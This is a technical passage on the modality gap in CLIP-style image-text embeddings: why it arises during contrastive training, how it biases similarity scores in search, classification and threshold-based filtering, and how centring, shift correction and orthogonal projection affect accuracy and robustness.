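The last term is the same for every pair, so it has no effect on the loss. The gap therefore matters only through the factor (1 − γ²), which the loss divides by the temperature. Widening the gap shrinks this factor, which has the same effect as raising the temperature and makes the model's probabilities more even. If CLIP's whole gap of 0.82 were an offset of this kind, closing it would change the loss as much as lowering the temperature from 0.01 to about 0.0083.

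At the start of training, many captions are closer to a wrong image than to their own. Confident probabilities then produce a high loss, and training reduces confidence partly by widening the gap. Yaras and colleagues proved that this happens when the coordinates u and v start out scattered at random. They also trained CLIP models from 100 different sets of random weights, and the gap grew during the first ten steps every time, by about 0.15 on average.

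Once the model matches most pairs correctly, greater confidence lowers the loss, so both the gap and the temperature begin to fall, but the temperature falls much faster. In the earlier example with photographs of a dog, a car and a lighthouse, halving the temperature to 0.005 would reduce the loss from about 0.08 to about 0.02 without moving any embedding. The loss is then so small that further training does little to close the gap.

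Yaras and colleagues proved that under these conditions the gap shrinks no faster than in proportion to 1/(log t)², where t is training time. At that rate, extending training from 10,000 steps to 100 million would only reduce the gap to a quarter of its size. When they trained CLIP on 2,048 MSCOCO pairs for 10,000 steps, the gap followed this curve from about step 100 onward.

The proof assumes parallel sheets, a low starting temperature, and matching pairs that are always more similar than mismatched ones by some minimum margin. It also assumes the temperature can fall indefinitely, whereas CLIP's training stops it at 0.01. But experiments directly support the central claim about temperature. In models that Yaras and colleagues trained from scratch on MSCOCO, the gap was 0.294 with a learned temperature and 0.019 with the temperature fixed at 0.1.

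An experiment by Schrodi and colleagues also fits the idea that the gap and the temperature can substitute for each other. They took their CC12M model trained on full captions and continued training it on quarter captions, which made the right caption harder to predict. They let one copy adjust its temperature during this training and froze the temperature in the other. The two copies' predictions ended up about equally uncertain, but the gap widened considerably more in the copy with the frozen temperature.

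SigLIP uses a different loss but also has a learned temperature. *Global Minimizers of Sigmoid Contrastive Loss* (Bangachev, Bresler and colleagues, 2025) proves that, with a learned temperature and bias, this loss can reach zero for a wide range of arrangements of the embeddings. A model can therefore reach the lowest possible loss without bringing images and texts together, which is how the paper explains the gap in SigLIP and CLIP.

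### Why the offset stops changing

Chowers and colleagues examined the forces on individual embeddings to see why two separate clusters do not simply move together. A training step moves the embedding of caption i in proportion to

$$(x_i-y_i)-\sum_{k=1}^{N}\frac{Q^x_{ki}+Q^y_{ki}}{2}\,(x_k-y_i)$$

Here Qˣ_ki is the probability the model assigns to caption i given image k, and Qʸ_ki is the probability of image k given caption i. The first term pulls the caption toward its own image, while the sum pushes it away from all the images, most strongly from those the model scores as likely matches.

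For each image, the probabilities of all the captions add up to 1. The total probability that one caption receives from all the images, S_i, does not have to be 1. In the example with the three photographs, S_i is 1.12 for "a red car", 1.00 for "a lighthouse at night" and 0.88 for "a dog on a beach".

Suppose the images form one tight cluster and the captions another, far away. From any caption, all the images lie in nearly the same direction, that of the gap vector g. The pull toward the images then has a strength of 1, and the push away from them has a strength of (1 + S_i)/2. The caption therefore moves away from the images if S_i is above 1 and toward them if it is below 1.

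The captions nearest to the images have S_i above 1 because they are slightly closer to every image than the other captions are. Training therefore pushes these captions away from the images and pulls the farthest captions closer, and it does the same to the image cluster. As a result, each modality's variance along the gap shrinks, which is the first theorem of Chowers and colleagues. The average of S_i over all captions is always exactly 1, so the pushes and pulls nearly cancel and the cluster's mean hardly moves.

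Their second theorem covers completely flat clusters, where all images have the same position a along some direction and all captions have the same position b. The pull on a caption in that direction is a − b, and the push is (1 + S_i)/2 times (a − b). If every S_i is 1, the two cancel and nothing moves in that direction again. In all other directions, each image and its caption keep moving closer until they coincide. The remaining gap is one constant vector at right angles to the content, as in the simple model that Zhang and colleagues proposed.

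Once the model confidently matches each image to its own caption, each caption receives almost all of its probability from a single image, so every S_i is close to 1. The loss is then close to zero, even though the gap remains.

The theorems rest on several assumptions:

- The first requires tight clusters that are far apart. The cone effect provides this: in 50 random starts of CLIP, Chowers and colleagues found that embeddings were much closer to their own modality's mean than the two means were to each other.
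- The second requires every S_i to equal 1 from some point in training onward. In simulations this became approximately true late in training, but it was not true at the beginning.
- Neither theorem proves that the clusters become completely flat before they start to spread out in other directions. The evidence for that step comes from simulations.
- The proofs treat embeddings as points that move independently, whereas changing the weights of a real encoder moves many embeddings at once. The proof of the second theorem also leaves out the rescaling to length one, although the gap survived in simulations that included it.

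The outcome also depends on temperature. In the simulations, an initial gap closed when the temperature was 1 or higher.

### Which accounts fit together

Most of these explanations can be combined, because they apply to different stages of training. The cone effect puts image and text embeddings in two separate clusters. Mismatched pairs then push the clusters farther apart, and some mismatches persist because captions are incomplete. Low temperature penalizes the remaining errors heavily, and once the model gets most pairs right, further training does almost nothing to close the gap. How much each cause contributes to the gap of 0.82 in the released CLIP model is unknown, since none of these experiments involved retraining a model at that scale.

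Two results on the cone effect that seem to conflict are consistent if a starting gap survives training only when the pairs are imperfect or the temperature is low. Schrodi and colleagues reject the cone effect as the main cause of the modality gap because their digit models closed a large starting gap when the captions were complete. In Liang and colleagues' retraining test, the starting gap made a lasting difference, but they used ordinary captions and a temperature of 0.01.

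The results for models that start without a gap are harder to reconcile. In the simulations by Chowers and colleagues, points that started without a gap never developed one at any temperature, but real encoders did in three separate studies. The difference may come from the encoders' shared weights or from the simulation's perfect pairs. However, encoders trained on identical photographs still had a gap of 0.06, which suggests that perfect pairs are not the full explanation.

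Researchers also still dispute the role of dimension collapse, in which embeddings vary in fewer dimensions than the space has. Yi, Douady and Chen (2025), in *Decipher the Modality Gap in Multimodal Contrastive Learning*, call it the true origin of the gap. They proved that, with unlimited data, the loss is lowest when every image coincides with its caption. In their analysis, the gap is zero even if each modality must stay within a cone of fixed width. A gap remains if images and texts lie in two different hyperplanes, flat slices of the space with one dimension fewer. The angle between the two average directions then settles at the smallest angle that the hyperplanes can form.

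Chowers and colleagues found counterexamples in both directions. Points that started out spread equally in every dimension still ended with a gap, and points that started out fully collapsed, with each modality varying in only one dimension, ended without one. The two groups disagree partly because Yi and colleagues worked out where the loss is lowest, while Chowers and colleagues followed the course of training, which can stall at a loss near zero with the gap still open. Yi and colleagues' proof therefore does not rule out the cone effect as a cause. In the simulations that ended with a gap, the embeddings became flat along the gap direction during training, so the same process that preserved the gap also removed a dimension.

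## How the gap enters a similarity score

The modality gap affects every image-text similarity score, but it can change a ranking only if it affects some of the ranked items more than others. Splitting the score into four terms shows when that happens.

### The four terms of a score

Write μ_x for the mean image embedding and μ_y for the mean text embedding. An image embedding x is then μ_x plus a content part a, which holds everything that distinguishes this image from the average image. A text embedding y is likewise μ_y plus a content part b. Their cosine similarity, x · y, multiplies out to

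$$x\cdot y=a\cdot b+\mu_x\cdot b+a\cdot\mu_y+\mu_x\cdot\mu_y$$

- The content match, a · b, is high if the image and the text differ from their averages in the same way. No other term depends on both the image and the text, so this is the signal a monitor needs.
- The text bias, μ_x · b, depends only on the text. It is high for texts that lie closer to the average image than most texts do.
- The image bias, a · μ_y, depends only on the image. It is high for images that lie closer to the average text than most images do.
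- The constant, μ_x · μ_y, is the same for every image-text pair.

In *Hide and Seek*, Tokas, Nair and colleagues (2026) write out this expansion for a search with the phrase "an image of a dog". They label the content match "what we want" and the other three terms "contamination". They assume that a picture of a dog and the phrase have the same content part, but the expansion is plain algebra and holds without that assumption.

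For CLIP on MSCOCO, Liang and colleagues found an average similarity of 0.47 between images and 0.51 between texts. Together with the gap of 0.82, these figures imply a constant of about 0.15 in every image-text score. A photograph and its own caption score about 0.30. Because the image and text biases both average zero over the dataset, the content match accounts for only about half of a typical matching score.

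### Why the query has to be centred

When a monitor ranks images for one text, the text is the same in every comparison. The text bias and the constant therefore add the same amount to every image's score and cancel. The image bias does not cancel, because it differs from image to image. Subtracting the mean text embedding from the query removes it:

$$(y-\mu_y)\cdot x=a\cdot b+\mu_x\cdot b$$

The text bias is still there, but it is the same for every image.

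Subtracting the mean image embedding from the images instead would lower every score for a query y by μ_x · y, leaving the order unchanged. The image bias comes from the average text embedding in the query, so only changing the query can remove it.

When a monitor ranks texts for one image, as in zero-shot classification, the image bias and the constant are the same for every text, so they don't affect the ranking. The text bias does affect it, and centring the image embedding removes that bias.

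The simple model that Zhang and colleagues proposed has neither bias, because it places both means exactly at right angles to all content. In CLIP, they measured small deviations from right angles, with a standard deviation of 0.06 in the cosine, and these produce differences in image bias of about 0.018. At CLIP's temperature of 0.01, a difference of that size between two scores multiplies the odds by about six, so even these small deviations can change which image ranks first.

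Sharma and Saxena tested how text bias affects classification. They took the direction that nearly coincides with g, subtracted the images' average position along it from each image, and left the texts unchanged. This removed the part of the text bias along that direction and changed 27% of the predicted labels. Accuracy fell from 60.7% to 58.7%, because 7.8% of the images went from a correct label to a wrong one and 5.8% went the other way.

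Text bias therefore carries some useful information. The contrastive loss depends on the whole score, so training can put useful information into any term that varies. The result doesn't show that centring is harmful in general, since subtracting the full means from both images and texts and then rescaling raised accuracy by 2.5 points in the same tests.

Tokas and colleagues centred the text query in a different task. Their method finds images that show a concept, hides the concept in each one, and records how much another model's output changes. They correlated the results with reference values for four encoders on two datasets. Centring the query improved the correlation in seven of the eight cases. The largest gain was for OpenCLIP on photographs of faces, from 0.186 to 0.349, but for CLIP on the same photographs the correlation fell from 0.409 to 0.371. When they also made the concept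 vectors orthogonal, centring helped in only four of the eight. Centring the query mathematically removes the image bias, but it may not make the remaining score more useful.

### A worked example

A space with three dimensions is enough to show these effects. Let every image and every text have the form

$$x=(0.8\cos\theta,\;0.8\sin\theta,\;0.6)\qquad y=(0.8\cos\varphi,\;0.8\sin\varphi,\;-0.6)$$

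The angles θ and φ stand for the subject, and the third coordinate depends only on the modality. Each vector has length one. If the subjects are spread evenly around the circle, the means are (0, 0, 0.6) and (0, 0, −0.6), and the gap is 1.2. Both biases are zero.

| Comparison | From the subject | From the third coordinate | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image and matching text | 0.64 | −0.36 | 0.28 |
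| Image and unrelated text, 90° apart | 0 | −0.36 | −0.36 |
| Two unrelated texts, 90° apart | 0 | 0.36 | 0.36 |

If a monitor compares images only with texts, the third coordinate adds −0.36 to every score, so the matching text still scores highest. But when a typed query searches images and texts together, an unrelated text scores 0.36 and the matching image only 0.28. A threshold of 0.3 misses the match and flags the unrelated text. No other threshold can flag only the match, because the match scores lower than the unrelated text.

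CLIP's actual scores on MSCOCO are less favourable still, at 0.51 for two random captions and 0.30 for a photograph and its own caption.

Ranking only texts can also go wrong if some texts lie closer to the images than others. Suppose one wrong label has a third coordinate of −0.2 instead of −0.6, so its first two coordinates have a combined length of 0.98. If its subject is 55° from the image's, the subject contributes 0.8 × 0.98 × cos 55°, or 0.45, and the third coordinate contributes 0.6 × (−0.2), or −0.12. The wrong label scores 0.33 and beats the correct one at 0.28 because it has a text bias of 0.24, while the correct label's text bias is zero.

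| Operation | Correct label | Wrong label |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.28 | 0.33 |
| Subtract the text mean from both labels | 0.64 | 0.69 |
| Subtract the image mean from the image | 0.64 | 0.45 |

Centring the labels raises both scores by 0.36 but leaves the wrong label ahead. Centring the query image restores the correct order.

### Mixed rankings and fixed thresholds

In a mixed index, the constant no longer cancels. A text query q has an average score of q · μ_y with the texts and q · μ_x with the images, so texts have an average advantage of

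$$q\cdot\mu_y-q\cdot\mu_x=-g\cdot q$$

Averaged over text queries, this advantage is 0.72 in the example and about 0.36 in CLIP on MSCOCO. In search tests by Li and colleagues, such an advantage caused a photograph of Mount Fuji to rank below an unrelated sentence.

Centring only the query reduces the advantage to −g · b, which is zero only if g is perpendicular to the query's content. Subtracting the mean of each candidate's modality from that candidate removes the average advantage but leaves the individual biases. A mixed search therefore needs both the query and the candidates centred, as in Li and colleagues' correction.

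A filter with a fixed threshold depends on the size of the score, so no term cancels automatically. If the filter's comparisons are all between an image and a text, its designer can correct for the constant by choosing the threshold on the same model and the same kind of data. Using a separate threshold for each forbidden concept also corrects for the text bias. No fixed threshold can correct for the image bias, because it differs for every image. Centring the concept's text embedding removes the image bias, but the designer then has to choose the threshold again.

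### Centring and shift correction

Written as formulas, centring followed by rescaling is

$$x'=\frac{x-\mu_x}{\|x-\mu_x\|}\qquad y'=\frac{y-\mu_y}{\|y-\mu_y\|}$$

Shift correction, which Liang and colleagues introduced to study the contrastive loss, moves the modalities toward each other by an amount λ and then rescales:

$$x'=\frac{x-\lambda g}{\|x-\lambda g\|}\qquad y'=\frac{y+\lambda g}{\|y+\lambda g\|}$$

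At λ = 0 nothing changes. At λ = 1/2 the two means coincide before rescaling, and larger values push them past each other.

In the worked example, a shift of 1/2 has the same effect as centring because the two means are exactly opposite. CLIP's means are not exactly opposite, so their midpoint, m = (μ_x + μ_y)/2, is not zero. A shift of 1/2 moves both means to m, whereas centring moves both to zero. Based on the MSCOCO figures, m has a length of about 0.57, compared with 0.41 for half the gap. CLIP's embeddings therefore share a large component that shift correction does not remove.

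This component also matters for attributing errors to the gap. The image mean is m + g/2, so the text bias can be written as

$$\mu_x\cdot b=m\cdot b+\tfrac{1}{2}\,g\cdot b$$

Only the part with g comes from the gap. The rest would favour the same texts even if the image and text means coincided.

Sato, Kiyama and colleagues (2026), in *When Modality Gap Reduction Fails*, expanded the shifted score before rescaling:

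$$(x-\lambda g)\cdot(y+\lambda g)=x\cdot y+\lambda\,x\cdot g-\lambda\,g\cdot y-\lambda^2\|g\|^2$$

For a given image, the only added term that differs between texts is −λ g · y. At λ = 1/2, this term exactly cancels the gap's contribution to the text bias. A larger shift reverses that contribution, and any shift changes which classes have an advantage.

### What rescaling changes

After centring, the embeddings no longer have length one. Rescaling the query to length one divides all its scores by the same number, which can change which candidates pass a fixed threshold but not their ranking. Rescaling the candidates divides each score by a different number, which can change the ranking too.

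Suppose the first candidate's content part has a length of 0.5 and a cosine of 0.9 with the query's. The second's has a length of 0.9 and a cosine of 0.6. With a query of length one, the scores before rescaling are 0.45 and 0.54, so the second candidate ranks higher. After rescaling, the scores are 0.9 and 0.6, so the first ranks higher.

The candidates that gain are the generic ones. For an image embedding of length one,

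$$\|x-\mu_x\|^2=1+\|\mu_x\|^2-2\,x\cdot\mu_x$$

An image similar to the average image therefore has a short content part, so rescaling increases the magnitude of its scores more than those of other images. In *The Double-Ellipsoid Geometry of CLIP*, Levi and Gilboa (2025) call an item's average similarity to the other items in a dataset its "conformity", and show that the item's similarity to the modality mean estimates it accurately. Rescaling after centring thus amplifies the scores of high-conformity items more, whether positive or negative.

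In the worked example, centring and rescaling all the embeddings raises the correct label's score from 0.64 to 1.00 and the wrong label's from 0.45 to 0.53. Rescaling helps in this example because the wrong label has the longer content part.

Deleting the gap direction can also considerably reduce performance. Sharma and Saxena deleted every embedding's coordinate along the main gap direction, once with rescaling and once without. Without rescaling, classification accuracy fell by 2.1 points and mean recall in ordinary image-text search fell by 0.071. (Mean recall is the average share of correct matches found in the top 1, 5 and 10 results.) With rescaling, accuracy fell by 9.1 points and mean recall by 0.143.

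In the search tests, multiplying each rescaled score by a power of the length the candidate had before rescaling brought mean recall back from 0.707 to 0.844, close to the original 0.851. The ranking therefore depended on information in the lengths. Centring differs from deleting a coordinate, so the size of the loss may differ too, but both operations leave candidates with unequal lengths.

Moving all the candidates by the same vector, whatever the vector, leaves their order by dot product unchanged, but rescaling them afterwards can also change that order. Chowers and colleagues proved a version of the rule for nearest neighbours by distance that requires the vector to be at right angles to every direction in which the candidates differ. This condition also keeps the candidates' lengths equal, so rescaling then leaves their order unchanged.

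Thresholds also need adjusting. *The Geometry of Compromise* reports that centring and rescaling bring the average score of unrelated image-text pairs in CLIP from about 0.15 to near zero, while matching pairs stay at about 0.3. A threshold of 0.15 would flag about half of all unrelated pairs before the correction and far fewer after it.

### Effects by monitoring task

The table treats the gap as a difference between the two means. It includes a linear classifier because the classifier's output is also a dot product, between an embedding and a list of learned weights.

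| Monitoring task | Effect of the gap | What to centre |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing images with stored images, or texts with texts | None, although the mean still raises all scores | Nothing on account of the gap |
| Ranking images for one typed query | The constant and text bias cancel, but images close to the average text are favoured | The query text |
| Choosing the best description of an image | The constant and image bias cancel, but texts close to the average image are favoured | The image |
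| Searching images and texts in one list | Can decide the result, by placing items of the query's own modality first | The query and every item, each by its own modality's mean |
| Flagging images that score above a threshold for a forbidden concept | A well-chosen threshold allows for the constant, but images close to the average text are flagged too easily | The concept's text, followed by a new threshold |
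| Applying one threshold to both images and texts | Can decide the result, by missing matches across modalities or flagging unrelated items within one | The query and every item, each by its own modality's mean |
| Applying a text-trained linear classifier to images | Shifts all image scores by the same amount, which cancels in a ranking but can decide a yes-or-no answer | Texts in training and images in use, each by its own modality's mean |

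## Correcting finished embeddings

Closing the modality gap in a finished model takes little compute, because it only moves vectors that the model has already produced, but it is an unreliable way to improve ordinary zero-shot classification or image-text retrieval. A small shift can raise accuracy by a point or two, though the direction that helps differs between tasks, and closing the gap completely can lower accuracy by 15 points. Li and colleagues designed their centring method, GR-CLIP, for a different case, in which a search mixes images and texts in one list.

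### Small gains in both directions

Liang and colleagues applied shift correction to CLIP on five classification tasks. They calculated a separate gap vector for each task, tried a range of distances and recorded the best result. They scored Hateful Memes by AUC and the other tasks by accuracy.

| Task | Original gap | Best gap | Better direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (photographs, 10 classes) | 90.1% | 90.8% | Larger |
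| CIFAR-100 (photographs, 100 classes) | 66.6% | 67.4% | Smaller |
| EuroSAT (satellite images) | 54.1% | 56.5% | Smaller |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 53.9% | 54.0% | Larger |
| Hateful Memes | 0.580 | 0.581 | Larger |

Even these gains are probably overestimates, because each was measured at the distance that scored best on the labelled test images. On larger samples, the differences for CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and EuroSAT were statistically significant (p < 0.01), but the p-values were calculated as if Liang and colleagues had chosen that distance in advance.

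CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 contain similar small photographs, but a larger gap works better for one and a smaller gap for the other. The datasets differ mainly in their class names, so the effect of a shift may depend on the candidate texts each image is compared with.

Chowers and colleagues found the same inconsistency when they moved only the text embeddings. Some models classified ImageNet photographs best with a slightly larger gap, while some retrieved MSCOCO captions best with the gap unchanged.

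Restrepo and colleagues report more consistent benefits, but on a different kind of task. They shifted the embeddings of two general and two medical models, concatenated each image embedding with its text embedding, and trained a linear classifier on the result. Closing part of the gap improved AUC across all eight datasets. Closing it completely sometimes reduced the gain slightly, particularly for the medical models on two sets of retinal photographs.

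This classifier never compares an image with a text, and the constant term in an ordinary linear classifier can absorb any fixed shift in its input. The improvement therefore probably comes from the rescaling after the shift, or from easier training, and is weak evidence about whether images and texts should be closer together.

### Comparing 98 models

If the gap limited performance, models with smaller gaps should perform better. Schrodi and colleagues tested this on 98 contrastive models, using ImageNet classification and the retrieval of MSCOCO captions for images. They measured the association with Kendall's τ, which is the share of model pairs that two measures put in the same order minus the share that they put in opposite orders. These are the values for models trained on more than 140 million image-text pairs:

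| Factor | MSCOCO retrieval | ImageNet classification |
|---|---|---|
| Distance between means | 0.148 (not significant) | 0.280 |
| Relative Modality Gap | −0.007 (not significant) | 0.169 |
| Model size | 0.579 | 0.620 |
| Embedding size | 0.620 | 0.668 |
| Number of training pairs | 0.252 | 0.206 |

On ImageNet, models with larger gaps tended to be more accurate. A τ of 0.280 means that in about 64% of pairs, the model with the larger distance between means was also the better classifier. The model with the larger embedding size was the better classifier in about 83% of pairs. Among the models trained on less data, neither measure of the gap correlated significantly with performance.

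This does not mean that a larger gap helps. Better models also tend to be bigger and to have longer embeddings. If those properties go along with a larger gap, they can produce the correlation by themselves. Schrodi and colleagues repeated the comparison within five groups of models, each trained on the same data, and on two tasks, which gave ten correlations for each measure of the gap. Smaller gaps went with better performance in seven of the ten for the Relative Modality Gap and in six for the distance between means.

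The reversal is weak evidence because the groups contained only 7 to 20 models and most of the correlations were not significant. Of the significant correlations, two were negative and one was positive for the Relative Modality Gap, while one was negative and one was positive for the distance between means. Grouping by training data also did not control for model size and embedding size, which had the strongest correlations.

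Such a comparison can mislead when it mixes types of model. Among ten models trained on DataComp-1B, a larger Relative Modality Gap correlated with better MSCOCO retrieval (τ = 0.244). But the ten included both ordinary CLIP models and CLIP-A models, whose training recipe gives larger encoders shorter captions and less of each image. Shorter captions widen the gap, and larger encoders improve retrieval. Within each type the correlation was negative (τ = −0.667 and −0.600), though neither value was significant.

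Schrodi and colleagues describe their evidence as "weak indications" but conclude that the gap is worth closing. The models they compare differ in many other ways, so the comparison cannot support a conclusion that firm. Changing the gap within a single model is a more direct test.

### Removing the dimensions that separate images from texts

A few dimensions account for most of the distance between the image and text means, so Schrodi and colleagues set them to zero one at a time, starting with the one where the means differed most, and rescaled the embeddings after each step. The gap shrank gradually in both CLIP and SigLIP, but retrieval performance dropped sharply after the first removals and then recovered only partly.

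The paper explains the drop with a small example. An image has the embedding (8, 0.6, 0.7, 0.3), its own caption has (5, 0.13, 0.035, 0.02), and a wrong caption has (5, 1.5, 0.7, 0.45). In all three, the first value is much larger than the others.

| Dimensions removed | Similarity to own caption | Similarity to wrong caption |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.995 | 0.975 |
| First | 0.822 | 0.917 |
| First and second | 0.993 | 0.986 |

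Without the first dimension, small differences in the others determine the similarity, and the wrong caption scores highest. Removing the second dimension happens to restore the right order. A dimension that separates the modalities can also affect which caption ranks first.

Shifting the embeddings instead of deleting dimensions avoided this damage but did not improve accuracy. For each word, such as "green", Schrodi and colleagues averaged the text embeddings of all the phrases that contain it, and built matching averages from images. On MIT-States, a collection of photographs of objects in different conditions, the shift raised the similarity between CLIP's word averages and image averages from 0.388 to 0.858. Accuracy barely changed, going from 19.74% to 19.70% for attributes and from 46.87% to 46.84% for objects. The shift adds the same vector to every word's embedding, so it can raise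 all the similarities together without ranking the correct word any higher.

A simple shift also cannot make two different neighbour orders agree before rescaling, because it moves a whole modality without changing the distances inside it. Schrodi and colleagues compared the order of neighbours among image embeddings with the order among text embeddings, on a scale where 0 means identical orders, 0.5 is what unrelated orders would give and 1 means reversed orders. CLIP scored 0.34 on CIFAR-10 but between 0.50 and 0.51 on CIFAR-100 and three subsets of ImageNet. SigLIP scored about 0.50 on all of them. The measure gives distant neighbours as much weight as near ones, so a score of 0.5 does not rule out some agreement about the closest neighbours.

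The information a correction removes may matter more than how much of the gap it closes. Dhimoïla and colleagues report that removing learned features active in only one modality nearly eliminated the gap without harming performance. They argue that the dimensions Schrodi and colleagues deleted also carried information that images and texts share, which would explain why retrieval got worse.

### Why a full shift concentrates predictions on a few classes

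Sato and colleagues traced the losses from shift correction to a bias in favour of certain classes. Write y_c for the text embedding of class c. In their expansion of the shifted score, the only added term that differs between classes is λβ_c, where

$$\beta_c=-g\cdot y_c=\mu_y\cdot y_c-\mu_x\cdot y_c$$

The class bias β_c does not depend on the image. It is high for a class whose text is close to the average text and far from the average image, and the shift raises that class's score for every image in the dataset.

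Suppose an image's true class k leads class c by some margin. The prediction switches from k to c if

$$\lambda(\beta_c-\beta_k)>x\cdot y_k-x\cdot y_c$$

In the earlier example of the pet photographs, "dog" scored 0.27 and "cat" 0.22. If the class bias of "cat" is 0.12 higher than that of "dog", a shift of strength 0.5 raises the score of "cat" by 0.06 relative to "dog", and the predicted label changes to "cat". The same happens to every other dog photograph where "dog" leads "cat" by less than 0.06. Predictions therefore become concentrated in the few classes with the highest bias.

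At a strength of 0.5, each modality moves half the distance between their means, so the means meet exactly. Sato and colleagues call this "over-correction", although the means do not pass each other. Rescaling can then reopen a small offset, because it divides each embedding by a different length. Restrepo and colleagues write the same setting as λ = 1, because they define λ as the fraction of the gap closed.

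It may seem odd that exactly closing the gap does harm, since it also cancels the gap's contribution to the text bias. The remaining text bias is the reason. After a full shift, both means lie at their old midpoint m, so class c gets an advantage of

$$m\cdot y_c=\tfrac{1}{2}(\mu_x\cdot y_c+\mu_y\cdot y_c)$$

Half of this advantage comes from how close the class text is to the average text, which has nothing to do with images. Training never adjusted the scores for this, because the contrastive loss compares images only with texts. Centring moves both means to zero instead of m, so it leaves no such term.

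### How strong the evidence for concentration is

Sato and colleagues tested correction strengths from −0.5 to 0.5 on ten datasets, mainly with a small CLIP model. Accuracy peaked just below a strength of about 0.1, which leaves roughly four-fifths of the offset in place. At 0.5, accuracy averaged 15.1 points lower than without correction.

They then checked whether β_c predicts which classes gain predictions. For each class, they counted the predictions at strength 0.5, the increase from before the shift, and the previously correct images that the shift wrongly moved into the class. The table gives the Spearman correlation of each count with β_c. A value of 1 means the two rank the classes identically, and 0 means no association.

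| Dataset | All predictions | Increase in predictions | New errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caltech101 | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.79 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.82 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.87 | 0.86 | 0.83 |
| DTD (textures) | 0.59 | 0.92 | 0.77 |
| EuroSAT | 0.61 | 0.98 | 0.80 |
| FGVC-Aircraft | 0.57 | 0.53 | 0.59 |
| Flowers102 | 0.75 | 0.62 | 0.80 |
| Food-101 | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| ImageNet | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.75 |
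| Oxford Pets | 0.75 | 0.78 | 0.79 |
| Mean | 0.74 | 0.80 | 0.78 |

All thirty correlations are positive, as the derivation predicts. The errors were also concentrated in a few classes. In the least accurate setting, 33,804 images across the ten datasets went from a correct class to a wrong one, and five classes per dataset received an average of 67% of them. CIFAR-10 and EuroSAT raise this average because they have only ten classes each. In the most accurate setting, 1,556 images went from a correct class to a wrong one, and 3,487 went from a wrong class to the correct one.

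These correlations alone do not establish the cause, so Sato and colleagues tested it by subtracting each class's bias, λβ_c, from its score after a full shift. Predictions became less concentrated on every dataset, and accuracy partly recovered on most of them. This is causal evidence that the class bias contributes to the problem. The incomplete recovery is unsurprising because the formula for the bias ignores rescaling.

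In a second intervention, Sato and colleagues centred the embeddings after shifting them. Accuracy varied by at most 0.7 points across all shift strengths, compared with an average of 18.5 points without centring. This result is less informative than it looks because it was almost guaranteed. Subtracting the mean undoes any constant shift, apart from small effects of the rescaling in between.

In the same experiment, centring the embeddings of an otherwise uncorrected model changed accuracy by between −4.2 points (on Flowers102) and +4.1 points (on EuroSAT). The gain on EuroSAT was 15.3 points when a generic prompt replaced the one that mentions satellite photographs. Centring avoids the damage caused by a full shift, but it is no more certain than a full shift to improve classification.

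The broader link between concentration and accuracy is only correlational. Sato and colleagues measured concentration with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if all classes receive the same number of predictions and approaches 1 if one class receives nearly all of them. Across the different strengths, a higher Gini coefficient went with lower accuracy on all ten datasets. The link was weaker for CLIPRefine, a method that narrows the gap with further training, and no test showed that concentration caused its errors.

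Neither a larger model nor more detailed prompts removed the problem. A larger CLIP model still lost 10.5 points on average at strength 0.5, and 22.0 on ImageNet. On CIFAR-100, Sato and colleagues replaced the short class prompts with detailed descriptions written by a language model. This raised the original accuracy from 62.3% to 63.5%, but a full shift still roughly doubled the Gini coefficient. A scoring rule called CSLS, which lowers the scores of classes that lie close to many images, halved the average loss to 7.4 points.

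All these experiments concern classification. In image-to-text retrieval from a fixed collection, every stored text would gain a bias in the same way, but Sato and colleagues did not test how much this would change search results.

### Moving only at right angles to the candidates

Chowers and colleagues developed a correction that leaves the class ranking alone. It uses only the part of the gap vector that is orthogonal to every direction in which the candidates differ. For classification, where the candidates are texts, the method has four steps:

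1. Calculate g from the means of the images and the texts.
2. Find the directions in which the candidate texts vary, using principal component analysis, and put them in the columns of a matrix V.
3. Remove those directions from the gap vector: g′ = g − VVᵀg.
4. Add g′, or a chosen fraction of it, to every text, and rank the texts by their distance from the image.

The correction does not change which text is nearest, because g′ is orthogonal to every difference between the texts. It therefore cannot raise accuracy on clean data. Chowers and colleagues instead propose it to improve robustness, which they define as the probability that the nearest neighbour stays the same when noise disturbs the candidates.

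To see why a smaller gap helps, take an image x and two texts, y₁ and y₂, with midpoint p. Text y₁ is the nearer one. Add independent noise with standard deviation σ to every coordinate of both texts, and adjust it so that the midpoint stays in place. The lead of y₁, measured in standard deviations of the noise in that lead, is

$$\frac{(y_1-y_2)\cdot x}{\sqrt{2}\,\sigma\,\|x-p\|}$$

Moving the texts toward the image, perpendicular to y₁ − y₂, leaves the numerator unchanged and shrinks the denominator, so the same noise is less likely to reverse the order.

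For example, suppose y₁ leads by 0.05 and σ is 0.025. If the image is 1.1 from the midpoint, the noise in the lead has a standard deviation of 0.039, and the order reverses about 10% of the time. At a distance of 0.73, the standard deviation is 0.026, and the order reverses about 3% of the time. In CLIP, a typical MSCOCO image is roughly 1.1 from the average caption with the gap and roughly 0.73 without it.

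The benefit depends on ranking by distance. A system that ranks by the dot product of vectors it hasn't rescaled, as some search indexes do, would gain nothing from this correction, because adding the same vector to every text changes neither the lead nor the noise in it.

The amount of usable gap also depends on the number of candidates. Ten class names vary in at most nine directions, so in a 512-dimensional space most of g can remain after the projection. A thousand class names can vary in all 512 dimensions, and then g′ is zero. Chowers and colleagues therefore also give an approximate version, which ignores directions in which the texts vary only slightly. On ImageNet and MSCOCO, with a threshold of 5% of the variance, this version reduced accuracy by less than 1% and improved robustness by up to about 10%.

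### Noise, quantization and rephrasing

Chowers and colleagues tested robustness to three kinds of disturbance. The first was random noise, which they added to the text embeddings 100 times for each setting. In every model they tried, robustness rose as the gap closed and fell as it widened, for both classification and multiple-choice questions about images. Accuracy without noise stayed the same. Several other noise distributions gave the same pattern on CIFAR-10.

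The second was quantization, which saves storage by rounding each coordinate to one of a fixed number of levels. Closing the gap before rounding made CLIP models more robust to it. Minimising the gap between the rounded embeddings worked better than minimising it between the originals, because rounding errors do not always average to zero.

However, the test rounded more coarsely than it needed to. Its levels covered a range from −3 to 3, but a coordinate of a 512-dimensional embedding of length one is typically about 0.04 in size, so most of the levels went unused. A system that fits the range to its data would make smaller rounding errors and probably gain less from the correction.

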